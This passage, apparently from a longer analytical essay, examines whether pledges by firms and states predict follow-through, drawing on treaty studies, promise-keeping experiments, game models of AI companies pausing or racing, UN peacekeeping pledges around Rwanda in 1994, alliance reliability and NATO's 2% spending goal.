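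Matching, like regression, can't rule out hidden causes, but only a rather precise coincidence would make them explain the whole difference between countries with the same recent record. Signing probably restrained governments for a year or two, but it probably explains less than half of the raw gap between signatories and other countries.

None of these estimates isolates the years in which compliance was most costly. Von Stein reports that among countries borrowing from the IMF, usually a sign of payments trouble, signatories were more likely to restrict payments than similar non-signatories. This is some evidence against the idea that countries keep such promises under pressure, but it comes from the model whose validity Simmons and Hopkins dispute.

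Simmons's list of breaches includes South Korea, which had kept its promise for seven years, and Singapore, which had kept its promise for twenty. Both imposed restrictions during the financial crisis that she dates to 1996–97. These cases seem to fit the sceptics' prediction that countries will comply for a long time and then break the promise when it becomes hard to keep. They should be read with some caution, because Greece, Israel, Oman and many other countries appear on the list in the same two years. A change in how the IMF recorded restrictions may explain some of these entries, and Simmons did not check whether the IMF's board had approved the restrictions.

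### What experiments on promises have found

Experimenters can randomly decide who gets the chance to make a promise, which nobody can do with countries and treaties. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students anonymously. The first student could take a safe option that paid both of them $5, or trust the second. If trusted, the second could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. A first student who received nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second had kept the $14 or the chance had failed. Without communication, 44% of the students in the second role chose the cooperative option. When they could first send a written message, 67% did.

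Reputation and law can't explain this result, since the players were anonymous and the messages had no legal force. Charness and Dufwenberg favoured the explanation that a promise raises what others expect, and people feel guilty about disappointing them. But people may also dislike breaking their word, whatever others expect.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or to avoid disappointing the other person. Pairs of players exchanged messages before one of them decided how to divide the money. Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what the new partner had been told, but the new partner did not know about it. Some deciders therefore faced a partner who was relying on someone else's promise. Deciders who had made a promise to their own partner cooperated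 73% of the time. Those whose new partner had a promise from someone else cooperated only 54% of the time, although the partner's expectations were about as high. People seemed to feel bound mainly by their own promises.

In both experiments, keeping a promise cost about as much as a cheap lunch. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines *Golden Balls*, a British television show with far larger prizes. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Before choosing, they talked face to face and usually assured each other that they would split.

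The jackpots averaged more than £13,000, and 53% of the 574 contestants split. A contestant who split a £13,000 jackpot with an average opponent therefore gave up about £3,400 on average (0.53 × £6,500). Cooperation was highest for the smallest jackpots and levelled off near one half as jackpots grew. The researchers suggest that people judge a sum by its surroundings, so a few hundred pounds feels like "peanuts" on a show where others play for tens of thousands. If that is right, the temptation to break a promise depends partly on what the promiser compares the gain with. A company might find a delay that costs $50 million much easier to accept during a $10 billion investment programme than in a quiet year.

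The show is weaker evidence about promises than about cooperation, because nobody assigned contestants at random to give their word, and with millions of viewers they had reasons to look honest that students in a laboratory lack. It can still help show whether some promises are better predictors than others. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) sorted the contestants' statements by whether the speaker stated an intention outright or only implied it, and by whether the statement was conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I will split if you do" adds a condition, and "I didn't come here to steal from anyone" only implies the intention.

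Contestants who hedged in either way were less likely to split. The researchers suggest that many people who intend to steal are reluctant to tell an outright lie, so they choose words they can later defend as true. If so, what a speaker avoids saying can help a listener predict what the speaker will do. The result doesn't show that making people speak plainly would make them honest. If everyone had to say "I will split", people who intended to steal would say it too, and the statement would be weaker evidence.

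A hedge in the first version of an organisation's written pledge is weak evidence of bad faith. A company's lawyers will hedge almost any public statement, whatever its executives intend, and making a pledge conditional on what others do may be reasonable if acting alone would achieve nothing. A later change from explicit to hedged wording, which some AI companies have made, is stronger evidence because general caution is less likely to explain it.

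Climate negotiators face a further difficulty because each country's restraint benefits others more than itself. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the method of the Paris Agreement, under which countries announce their own targets and then review one another's efforts. Groups of players agreed on a target, pledged individual contributions and then decided how much money to give. Some groups also reviewed each other's behaviour. Review led players to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had little effect on what they contributed.

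An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), helps explain when pledges do hold. Each group had to contribute enough to prevent a simulated catastrophe. When players knew exactly how much that was, most groups pledged the amount and contributed it, because anyone who held back risked losing everything. When the required amount was uncertain, players contributed well below their pledges and the groups failed. Players could make the same promises in both versions, but if the others kept theirs, it was in a player's interest to do the same only when the amount was known.

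### From individuals to firms and states

In the laboratory, the person who makes a promise is also the one who has to keep it, but in a company or government that often falls to someone else. Vanberg's players kept other people's promises less often than their own, and a minister or chief executive who inherits a pledge is in much the same position. An executive may also feel bound by conflicting duties, such as a duty to shareholders, and can share responsibility for a breach with a board, a legal department and advisers. The personal obligation that students felt over a few dollars is probably weaker in such settings.

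Organisations also have ways to reinforce a promise that students in a laboratory lack. They can give a compliance officer the power to delay a decision, write the promise into contracts, or tie it to a reputation that outlasts any one executive. Whether these measures make up for the weaker sense of duty is uncertain. The experiments, whose largest stakes were around £100,000, don't show what a board would do if keeping a promise meant giving up a market worth billions.

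Even if promising changes conduct, parties may still break most of their costly promises. Suppose 70% of firms would run a cheap safety test without having promised to, and 90% would after promising; 20% would delay a profitable product without a promise, and 40% would with one. The promise adds 20 percentage points in each case, so its effect is just as large when compliance is costly. But most firms would still break the second promise, so someone who expected firms to keep it because they had kept the first would usually be wrong.

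## The view that follow-through depends on enforcement and on rivals

When a promise falls due, the promiser has to decide again whether to keep it. On the third view, that decision depends mostly on the consequences of breaking the promise and on what rivals are doing, and much less on the promise itself. The oil tanker case described earlier fits this view well. Almost all operators complied once ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, and there is no reason to think they had become more honest.

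If this view is right, the penalties a company faces and the position of its competitors predict whether it will keep a promise that has become hard to keep better than its record does.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The distinction between tying hands and sinking costs comes from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), a paper on how a government can convince others that it means what it says. A leader ties his hands by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning, and sinks costs by mobilising troops.

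Suppose an AI company makes a safety pledge to have outsiders test its next model before release. It could tie its hands by signing contracts that require it to refund customers $200 million if it skips the test, or sink costs by spending $50 million now on outside tests of its older models.

These measures have very different effects on the company's incentives when it has to decide whether to keep its promise. Suppose that skipping the test would earn the company $150 million. With the refund clause, it would owe $200 million in refunds and lose $50 million overall by skipping. If it had instead spent $50 million in advance, it would still gain $150 million by skipping, because it can't get the money back either way. Outsiders may learn something about the company's intentions from the advance spending, but that spending gives the company no new reason to comply. The refund clause does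 give it a reason, but only up to a point. If skipping the test would earn $1 billion, the company could pay the refunds and still be $800 million ahead.

Even as evidence of intentions, sunk costs are useful only if an insincere company would be unwilling to pay them. Suppose a company must spend $50 million to be believed, and being believed is worth $20 million a year. A company that means to keep its promise expects to gain $200 million over ten years, so it will pay. A company that expects to break its promise after a year would gain only $20 million, so it won't. But if the temptation to break the promise is five years away, the insincere company expects to gain $100 million first, so it will pay too. Many AI safety pledges concern dangers that may not appear for years, so early spending on them is weaker evidence of intentions than it seems.

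In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal by sending it and then backing down. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but also makes victory more likely if war comes, which makes fighting more attractive. When one action has both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A company that hires a large testing team is in a similar position. The salaries are a sunk cost, but the team might also cut the delay from a safety test from four weeks to one. That would make the company's promise easier to keep, which is a better reason to expect compliance than the size of the wage bill.

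A penalty also has to be hard for the promiser to remove. A company can quickly delete a penalty from its own policy, but would need its customers' consent to remove one from their contracts.

### A game of pausing

Rivals matter because restraint can be worthwhile if others also show it but ruinous if they don't. Suppose two AI companies have each promised to pause work on a dangerous model, and each must choose between pausing and racing ahead without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and the other faces the same payoffs.

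| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3, or 5 if the model is especially valuable | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average. If a lone racer gets 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so pausing pays if

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

A company that puts the chance at 70% should pause, since it expects 2.8 from pausing and 2.7 from racing. If a rumour lowers its estimate to 60%, it should race, even though its values and its promise haven't changed.

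If a lone racer gets 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Pausing would match or beat racing only if *p* were at least 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paused.

Now suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any company that races. Racing is then worth 0.5 + 3*p*, and pausing pays if

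4*p* ≥ 0.5 + 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

More generally, a penalty of *F* lowers the required probability to 2 − *F*. A penalty below 1 has no effect, and one of 2 or more makes pausing worthwhile even for a company that is sure its rival will race. These figures assume that the regulator catches every breach. If it catches only half, it needs a penalty of 3 to match the effect of a penalty of 1.5 that is always imposed.

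The penalty must also apply to both companies. If only one faces the penalty of 1.5, the other still does better by racing, whatever the first does. The first company can predict this and will race too, because racing leaves it with 0.5 after the penalty, while pausing alone leaves it with nothing. A tough national law could fail in this way if the main rival is abroad.

A company could pause every time a lone racer's reward is 3, build an excellent record, and then race the first time the reward is 5. Similarly, a company that raced last year may pause this year because a penalty has come into force. The game doesn't include future interactions, but if the same companies expect to meet again, the value of staying trusted deters racing as a penalty would, up to the limit calculated earlier.

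### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company that fears pausing alone can promise to pause only if others do too. Some AI companies have attached such conditions to their promises to pause. These conditions can make restraint more likely, though critics often treat them as an excuse.

Return to the game in which a lone racer gets 5, without any penalty, and suppose that each company has promised to pause for as long as the other does. A company that starts racing gets the higher reward only until its rival notices and races too. If it can race unnoticed for a share *x* of the period, it gets

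5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 3*x*.

If *x* is below 2/3, this is less than the 4 it would get by pausing. Two conditional pledges can therefore hold without a regulator, provided each company can see fairly quickly what the other is doing. An unconditional promise to pause does not deter the rival, which could race and get 5.

People often behave in the way that conditional pledges require. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, tested the idea that people will contribute to a shared benefit if they believe others are contributing similar amounts. They let players commit in small steps, so that nobody had to risk giving far more than the rest of the group. Their first experiment gave evidence that such commitments can increase total contributions.

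Under conditional pledges, two companies that each say "we will pause if you do" can both keep racing while they wait for the other to pause first, without breaking their word. An agreed date, or an outsider with authority to declare that the pause has begun, would solve this. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of companies grows. If a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If a single racer is enough to ruin those who pause, that is below the two-thirds needed in the milder version of the game.

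A forecast of whether a company will pause has to include the chance that its pledge's condition is met. Suppose a company has pledged to pause if its rivals do, and there is a 30% chance that they will. If they pause, the company will keep its pledge 90% of the time, and if they don't, it will race. The chance that it breaks its pledge is then only 3%, even though the chance that it pauses is only 27%.

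### Pledges and sanctions in a model of an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem in a larger model. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000 over an average of 100 rounds and share a small market income each round. A safe developer pays a cost of 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and, in the main example, moves at speed 1.5. An unsafe developer runs a risk, *p*ᵣ, of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

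If we ignore the safety cost and the market income, which are small next to the prize, two safe developers each get an average reward of 50 per round. Two unsafe developers each get 75(1 − *p*ᵣ), because they finish sooner but may lose everything. If only one is safe, the unsafe one gets 150(1 − *p*ᵣ) and the safe one gets nothing.

Developers are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when 50 > 75(1 − *p*ᵣ), which means a risk above about 33%. But in this model developers don't choose what is best for the group. They belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Safe conduct spreads more readily than unsafe conduct only if its rewards against the two types of rival add up to more:

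50 + 0 > 150(1 − *p*ᵣ) + 75(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 7/9, about 78%.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but the population drifts towards unsafe development. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and both versions of the pause game fall within it. At a risk of 50%, a lone unsafe developer gets 75, compared with 50 if both are safe, so a developer is tempted to race whether or not it trusts its rival. At 70%, a lone unsafe developer gets only 45, so a developer that trusted its rival to be safe would choose to be safe too.

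Han and colleagues then let two developers pledge, before a race, to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that pledges may keep its word or cheat, and one that refuses may race openly or act safely anyway. Under the most important strategy in the model, a developer pledges, acts safely with anyone who also pledges, races against anyone who refuses, and punishes a partner who cheats.

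Punishment slows the cheat down, in the main example from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer. The punisher also loses 0.3 or 1 in speed, depending on how efficient the punishment is. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing, and the developers who kept their word lose nothing.

Pledges helped most at moderate risk. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, conditional punishers became the most common type. At a risk of 60%, unsafe conduct was rarer when developers could make pledges than when they could only punish each other, for most of the punishment strengths Han and colleagues tried. At 75% and 90%, safe conduct prevailed with or without pledges. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats could survive. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, but halving its strength to 0.5 made it less effective in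 the dilemma zone.

When the risk was below 33%, pledges had a different benefit. Efficient punishment of all unsafe conduct discouraged developers from taking risks even when they would have gained from doing so. When only developers who had pledged could be punished, the others remained free to take those risks.

Only signing is voluntary in this model. Once two developers have agreed, a developer that breaks the agreement faces a sanction that may make it lose the race. The model therefore supports pledges with penalties, but it gives little reason to rely on the unenforced pledges that AI companies have usually made. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If an accident could kill members of the public, a 20% risk would be unacceptable even if both developers were willing to take it, and letting them opt out would be a serious flaw.

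### Starting with small stakes

Parties that can't arrange a penalty may still be able to control how much they have at stake. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. Together they set the stakes of their relationship, starting small and raising them over time, and in each period each partner chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the related *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best arrangements quickly separate reliable partners from unreliable ones, and two reliable partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. The reason for starting small, according to a research grant summary listed by Grantome, is that a party that wouldn't gain from lasting cooperation may cheat early, when it can do little damage.

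This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that a clever opportunist behaves well on small matters and waits for a large one. Whether an opportunist cheats early or waits depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose cooperating earns a partner the stake, while cheating earns three times the stake but ends the relationship. An impatient partner counts next period's gains at half their value. If the stake is 1 now and will be 1.2 next period, it gets 3 by cheating now, and 1 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.8 by cooperating now and cheating next time. It cheats at once, and the other side loses little. If the stake will double instead, waiting is worth 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so it cooperates now and cheats later. A patient partner that counts next period's gains at 80% would cooperate now in both cases.

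Raising the stakes in small, predictable steps can expose an opportunist who would gain by waiting for a sudden jump. Starting small can also test competence. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) analyses the trial orders and pilot projects that firms use to find out whether a new partner in a developing country can carry out a large project.

Economists tested gradual increases in stakes in an experiment at Renmin University of China in July 2010. They placed 256 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In each period, every player had 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. Otherwise, those who had contributed lost their stake. Eighteen groups faced a stake of 14 from the start, 18 faced a stake of 2 for six periods and then 14, and 18 faced stakes that rose from 2 to 12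 in steps of 2 before reaching 14. Players did not know the future stakes.

| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups in which all four contributed in period 7, at a stake of 14 | The same in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 throughout | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Groups with a constant stake of 2 had succeeded about 70% of the time, but fewer than half of those that had just succeeded at 2 then succeeded at 14. Among groups with rising stakes, more than 90% of those that had just succeeded at 12 succeeded at 14. Past cooperation thus predicted cooperation at a high stake much better when the earlier stake was nearly as high.

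The samples were small, and the difference between gradual and sudden increases over the last six periods was marginally significant (*p* = 0.06). The players earned about $3 each. Nobody could profit by betraying a group whose other members contributed, so the experiment resembles the pause game in which a lone racer gets 3. The results suggest that gradual increases help people trust one another, but the experiment doesn't test whether they expose opportunists. The trust was also specific to the group. When the economists mixed the players into new groups, 86% of those who had experienced gradual increases contributed in the first period, compared with 74% of the others, but the difference disappeared by the next period.

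AI companies may not get the chance to build trust in this way. For several years, a company's promises might require only a few days of testing, and then, with the next model, require it to shelve its main product.

### Inspections, threats and past records

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. The pause game would predict this, because a firm that knows inspectors are visiting its competitors has less reason to fear that those competitors will undercut it by cheating.

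Facilities were less likely to follow through, however, if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. One possible reason is that a firm that promises to regulate itself to escape a penalty has what it wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. Another is that threats make managers see compliance as something the regulator wants rather than as their own responsibility. In either case, a government that extracts a pledge by threatening a company shouldn't assume that the threat will keep the company compliant after officials turn to other matters.

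Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Past conduct therefore helped predict which firms would follow through, which counts against the view that only penalties and rivals matter. The finding also fits the earlier point that a broken promise is more informative than a kept one. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional deterrence. Their results don't show how the same facilities behaved when compliance suddenly became much more expensive.

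### Whether enforced parties would have complied anyway

High compliance with enforced promises may be misleading in the same way as high compliance with treaties. A company that intends to keep its promise can accept a $200 million penalty for breaking it at no expected cost, while one that expects to break it will refuse. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways such institutions work. If accepting a penalty is mainly a signal, it reveals which parties would have complied anyway and does little to change their behaviour.

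The error could be large. Suppose 60 of 100 companies accept a penalty clause, and 90% of them keep their promise, compared with 30% of the 40 that refuse. If 80% of those that accepted would have complied without the clause, it raised their compliance by only ten points, much less than the 60-point difference between the two groups. Forcing the clause on the other 40 might raise their compliance by more or less than ten points, and we can't tell which from these figures.

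The best reply is that wanting enforcement doesn't prove a company would have kept its promise without it. The company may want enforcement because it knows that competition would otherwise push it to break the promise. In the pause game, when a lone racer gets 5, both companies race without a penalty and get 2 each. If both face a penalty of 1.5 for racing, each can safely pause if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to pause, and if both pause they get 4 each. Both may therefore ask for the penalty even though neither would have paused without it.

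Companies that expect a commitment to be easy to keep may also agree to a penalty for breaking it, then later find the commitment hard to keep. The penalty then holds them to it even if they would no longer choose to comply, provided the penalty is still larger than the gain from a breach.

Neither reply shows how much compliance is due to enforcement. To measure that, researchers would need penalties or inspections that changed for reasons unrelated to the companies' intentions, such as a court ruling or a random choice of which firms to inspect. The tanker rules come fairly close, because ports could detain any ship without the certificate, even if its owner had never wanted the rule.

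## States that pledged troops and military help

A government that keeps its soldiers at home faces no penalty like the detention that ports could impose on an oil tanker. Soldiers sent to keep a pledge can also die. In *Military Component of United Nations Peace-keeping Operations*, Abraszewski, Hennes and colleagues (1995) counted 1,289 deaths among UN peacekeepers up to May 1995, 841 of them in ongoing missions. The dispute is over whether a government that offers its forces in peacetime will send them when the mission is dangerous.

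### What governments registered with the UN

The UN began building its stand-by system in 1993. A government that joined told UN planners which units, specialists or equipment it might lend to a peacekeeping mission, and how soon it could send them. The UN press release *Security Council Invites Member States to Provide Information on Elements They Might* (1995) states that contributions were voluntary and that a stand-by arrangement created no "automatic obligation" to take part.

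Governments therefore decided case by case, after learning where the troops would go and what they would face. The Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* reports that the United States and Germany refused to set aside units even on those terms, although the United States gave the UN a list of capabilities it could offer, such as transport aircraft.

The UN asked governments to have individuals ready within 7 days, the units that would receive the rest of the force within 14, and all other units within 30. Few governments could do this, and many said they would need more than 90 days. Their answers were useful to planners, but they also show that a government could appear as a participant by listing a battalion it already had, without making it any readier.

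### Rwanda, May 1994

On 3 May 1994, almost four weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council (1994) welcomed the plans for stand-by arrangements and stressed the importance of deploying peacekeepers quickly. On 21 April it had voted to cut UNAMIR, the existing UN mission in Rwanda, to about 270 people. On 17 May it reversed that decision and authorised a force of 5,500, often called UNAMIR II.

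At that time, 19 governments had promised to keep troops on stand-by for the UN, but none agreed to contribute. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, reported this in paragraph 43 of his *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace* (1995).

The plan was to deploy the force in three phases over one month, with a full battalion protecting Kigali and its airport in the first week. The 1999 independent inquiry (report on ReliefWeb) found that UNAMIR had 503 troops on 19 June and 550 on 25 July, a tenth of its authorised strength. Some of these troops had been in Rwanda since before the genocide, so fewer than 550 were new arrivals. By 25 July the killing had ended, after claiming between 500,000 and one million lives. France's ambassador to the UN, Dejammet (1996), wrote in *Letter dated 18 January 1996 from the Permanent Representative of France* that UNAMIR II took six months to deploy.

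Delay alone doesn't prove that governments were afraid of the mission. In February 1993 the Council added three infantry battalions to its observer mission on the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and one was not fully in place until January 1994. The original UNAMIR also took months to build up, although it arrived after a peace agreement and both sides wanted it there. The Council created it on 5 October 1993, and Belgian and Bangladeshi troops were in Kigali by early December. The forces for its second phase, which was to bring it to 2,548 people, were in place by March 1994.

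Two months after authorisation, the first Rwandan mission had a battalion in the capital, while the second had received almost nobody, even though the need was far greater. The two missions took a similar time to reach full strength, but slow procedures can't explain why all 19 governments refused.

Some governments were willing to send troops but lacked the means. Ghana was prepared to send troops at once, according to the United Nations' *Historical Background*, but they had to wait for armoured personnel carriers from other countries. A few other African governments were willing if someone else provided money and transport. The managerial school emphasised this kind of incapacity, but it does not explain why governments that had vehicles and aircraft did not provide them.

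France showed how fast a capable government could move. On 22 June the Council authorised a French-led operation in south-western Rwanda, and France launched it the next day under its own command. France had told a Security Council summit in January 1992 that it could provide the UN with up to two contingents of 1,000 troops within two weeks. Four years later, in the ambassador's letter, France was still promising to submit the detailed descriptions that UN planners would need in order to use these troops.

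Belgium and Ghana, which both already had troops in UNAMIR, show the clearest contrast. Belgium had sent soldiers while Rwanda was fairly calm, and withdrew them after Rwandan troops killed ten in the first days of the genocide. Ghana kept its contingent there throughout and then offered more troops. Both countries had good records as contributors before April 1994, and an observer could not have told from those records which would stay. By the end of May, Ghana had stayed under fire, which was much stronger evidence than its earlier record. Two countries can't establish a rule, but the contrast fits the earlier argument that the greatest loss or risk a party has accepted is the most informative part of its record.

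### Why states resisted a rapid reaction force

After Rwanda, Boutros-Ghali proposed a rapid reaction force for emergencies. Several countries would each contribute a unit, perhaps a battalion, which would stay at home but train to a common standard, use compatible equipment and take part in joint exercises. The Netherlands suggested a brigade whose members the UN would recruit individually. Abraszewski and colleagues put its cost at $250–300 million a year. The brigade would have removed the main weakness of the stand-by system, which was that governments could keep their soldiers at home.

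The United States opposed a rapid reaction force because it thought that committing troops in advance would restrict its military planning and could leave it short-handed in another crisis. The Congressional Research Service adds that the United States might have had to pay much of the cost and fly other countries' soldiers to the mission, and that Congress might have lost influence over the decision to take part. *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'* records that some other governments feared the UN would use the force in internal conflicts and so erode state sovereignty. Nigeria, a major contributor of peacekeepers, preferred to improve the stand-by system.

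In the UN Security Council's *3492nd Meeting* (1995), Italy's ambassador complained of a "huge gap between availability in theory and availability in practice". He suggested that a rapid reaction force could develop from the stand-by system, but deploy only after the participating countries had consented. That would have preserved the right to refuse that the 19 governments had just used.

In February 1995 the Council made better stand-by arrangements its first priority and did not mention the proposed force. The Government of Canada's *Towards a Rapid Reaction Capability for the United Nations* (1995) proposed, as a compromise, a "vanguard" of up to 5,000 soldiers and civilians under a permanent planning headquarters. The vanguard's members would also come from enhanced stand-by arrangements.

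Governments were willing to sink some costs in planning and training but not to tie their hands. The proposals that won support left the UN as dependent as before on what each government would decide when asked for troops. That doesn't prove governments meant to refuse the next request. A government may have good reason to keep control over whether its soldiers join a badly planned mission, and many parliaments insist on a say.

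By May 1995, 41 governments had joined the system or said they would, offering about 72,000 people. By the end of October, 47 had confirmed commitments totalling 55,000. The number of governments had more than doubled within 18 months of the complete refusal over Rwanda, so membership alone made the system look as if it was thriving.

### From the roster to the readiness system

Denmark and several partners built a joint brigade for UN missions, and each member kept the right to decide whether its own troops would join a mission. The brigade deployed in 2000 to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea, after the two countries had agreed to stop fighting, and its members closed it in 2009.

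A panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reviewed UN peacekeeping in 2000. By then the stand-by roster had grown much larger, to nearly 150,000 people, but the panel reported that governments refused requests for military units far more often than they agreed to them.

In 2015 the UN replaced the Standby Arrangements System with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System. A unit starts at the lowest level when a government registers it, and moves up after UN staff have visited and checked its training and equipment. At the top level, the government pledges to deploy the unit within 60 days of a request. These checks make it harder to list a battalion that exists only on paper, and they let planners see which units lack vehicles before an emergency, but they do not oblige a government to agree to a request.

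Governments now announce many of their offers at pledging conferences. They promised more than 40,000 troops and police at a summit in New York in September 2015, and more than 70 governments made pledges at a ministerial meeting in Berlin in May 2025. These totals make it hard to calculate how often governments keep their pledges, since a unit may stay at home because its government refused to send it or because the UN never asked for it. The UN created no large new peacekeeping mission between 2014 and the Berlin meeting, so most of these pledges have never faced a test like that of May 1994.

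A mission to Haiti outside the readiness system better shows what happens when the work is dangerous. In October 2023 the Security Council authorised a Kenyan-led force to help the Haitian police fight armed gangs. The plan was for 2,500 people, and several governments offered personnel. Two years later the force had only about 1,000, most of them Kenyan police. Because the mission relied on voluntary donations, the shortfall reflects other governments' reluctance to pay as well as to send people.

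### How often allies honour their treaties

Alliances look more dependable than the UN roster. An ally usually promises to act if a specified event occurs, such as an attack on its partner, and doesn't keep a general right to refuse. No court can force a country to fight, so these promises are a test of whether governments keep their word when doing so could lead to thousands of deaths.

In an early count, the political scientist Alan Sabrosky (1980) found that allies fought alongside their partners in only about 27% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this figure was misleading because it ignored each treaty's terms. A country that has promised help only against Russia breaks no promise by staying out of its partner's war with Italy. The three researchers read the treaties to see which wars triggered an obligation, then checked whether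 the allies kept their promises. They found that states honoured their alliances 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the period to 2003 and found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments in war about 50% of the time. The rate was 66% before the end of the Second World War and 22% afterwards.

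The longer period explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two studies, since their figures for the earlier years also differ. The figures depend on which treaties researchers include, when they think a war triggers an obligation, how much help they consider enough, and whether they count countries or alliances. Suppose ten countries have promised to defend one another, and when one is attacked, three of the other nine send troops. Counting by country gives a rate of 33%, while counting by alliance gives either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the researchers decide that the alliance as a whole kept its promise. Large regional pacts can therefore lower the rate in a count by country.

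Measured compliance also depends on the kind of promise. Staying neutral in a partner's war usually takes much less sacrifice than joining it, so a sample with many neutrality pacts will tend to show better compliance than a sample of promises to fight. None of these figures holds the level of sacrifice constant.

A deeper problem is that the most reliable alliances may seldom appear in the data, because governments are less likely to attack a country if they expect its allies to help. To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are 800 firm alliances, in which the allies would always fight, and 200 weak ones, in which they would fight 30% of the time. Attackers can partly tell the difference, so they attack 2% of the firm alliances and 20% of the weak ones.

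| | Firm alliances | Weak alliances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Attacked | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Honoured when attacked | 16 | 12 | 28 |

The observed rate is 28 out of 56, or 50%, but if all 1,000 were attacked, allies would fight in 860 cases, or 86%. A low rate in wartime is therefore compatible with allies who would usually fight. Attackers' avoidance of reliable alliances may also explain part of the fall after 1945, if nuclear weapons and standing armies made the strongest alliances especially dangerous to attack. NATO's members have invoked their mutual-defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

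The bias from deterrence makes allies look less reliable than they are. Selection makes the treaties look more effective than they are, since governments tend to ally with countries they would want to defend anyway. The two biases affect different quantities, so they don't cancel out. Deterrence is the main concern when forecasting whether an ally will fight, and selection is the main concern when asking whether the treaty made it fight.

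A later study, Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that states were more likely to break an alliance commitment if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The commitment reflected what a government wanted at the time, and it predicted the state's conduct less well as those conditions changed.

### NATO's 2% pledge

NATO members have also promised to spend money on their own forces. In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, their leaders agreed in Wales that those spending less than 2% of national output on defence would halt any decline and "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". The cost of compliance was large and easy to see. To reach 2%, a country spending 1% had to find another 1% of its output every year from taxes, borrowing or other programmes.

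NATO publishes each member's defence spending. The figures up to 2024 come from its *Defence Expenditure of NATO Countries (2014–2024)*, and the last row comes from its August 2025 estimates.

| Year | Members at or above 2% | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 28 | 11% |
| 2020 | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| 2022 | 7 of 30 | 23% |
| 2023 | 10 of 31 | 32% |
| 2024 (estimate) | 23 of 32 | 72% |
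| 2025 (estimate) | 31 of 32 | 97% |

Iceland, which has no armed forces, is the exception in the last row. The early rise overstates members' progress, because many of their economies shrank during the pandemic in 2020, which raised defence spending as a share of output. NATO also revises old figures, so the counts vary slightly between editions.

For most of the decade, the majority were not on course to reach 2%, and some said so openly. In 2019 Germany's defence minister set 2031 as the date for reaching it, seven years after the deadline. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the German chancellor announced a special fund of €100 billion and promised to spend more than 2% a year. Together, the European members and Canada spent 1.43% of output on defence in 2014, about 1.5% in 2019 and an estimated 2.02% in 2024.

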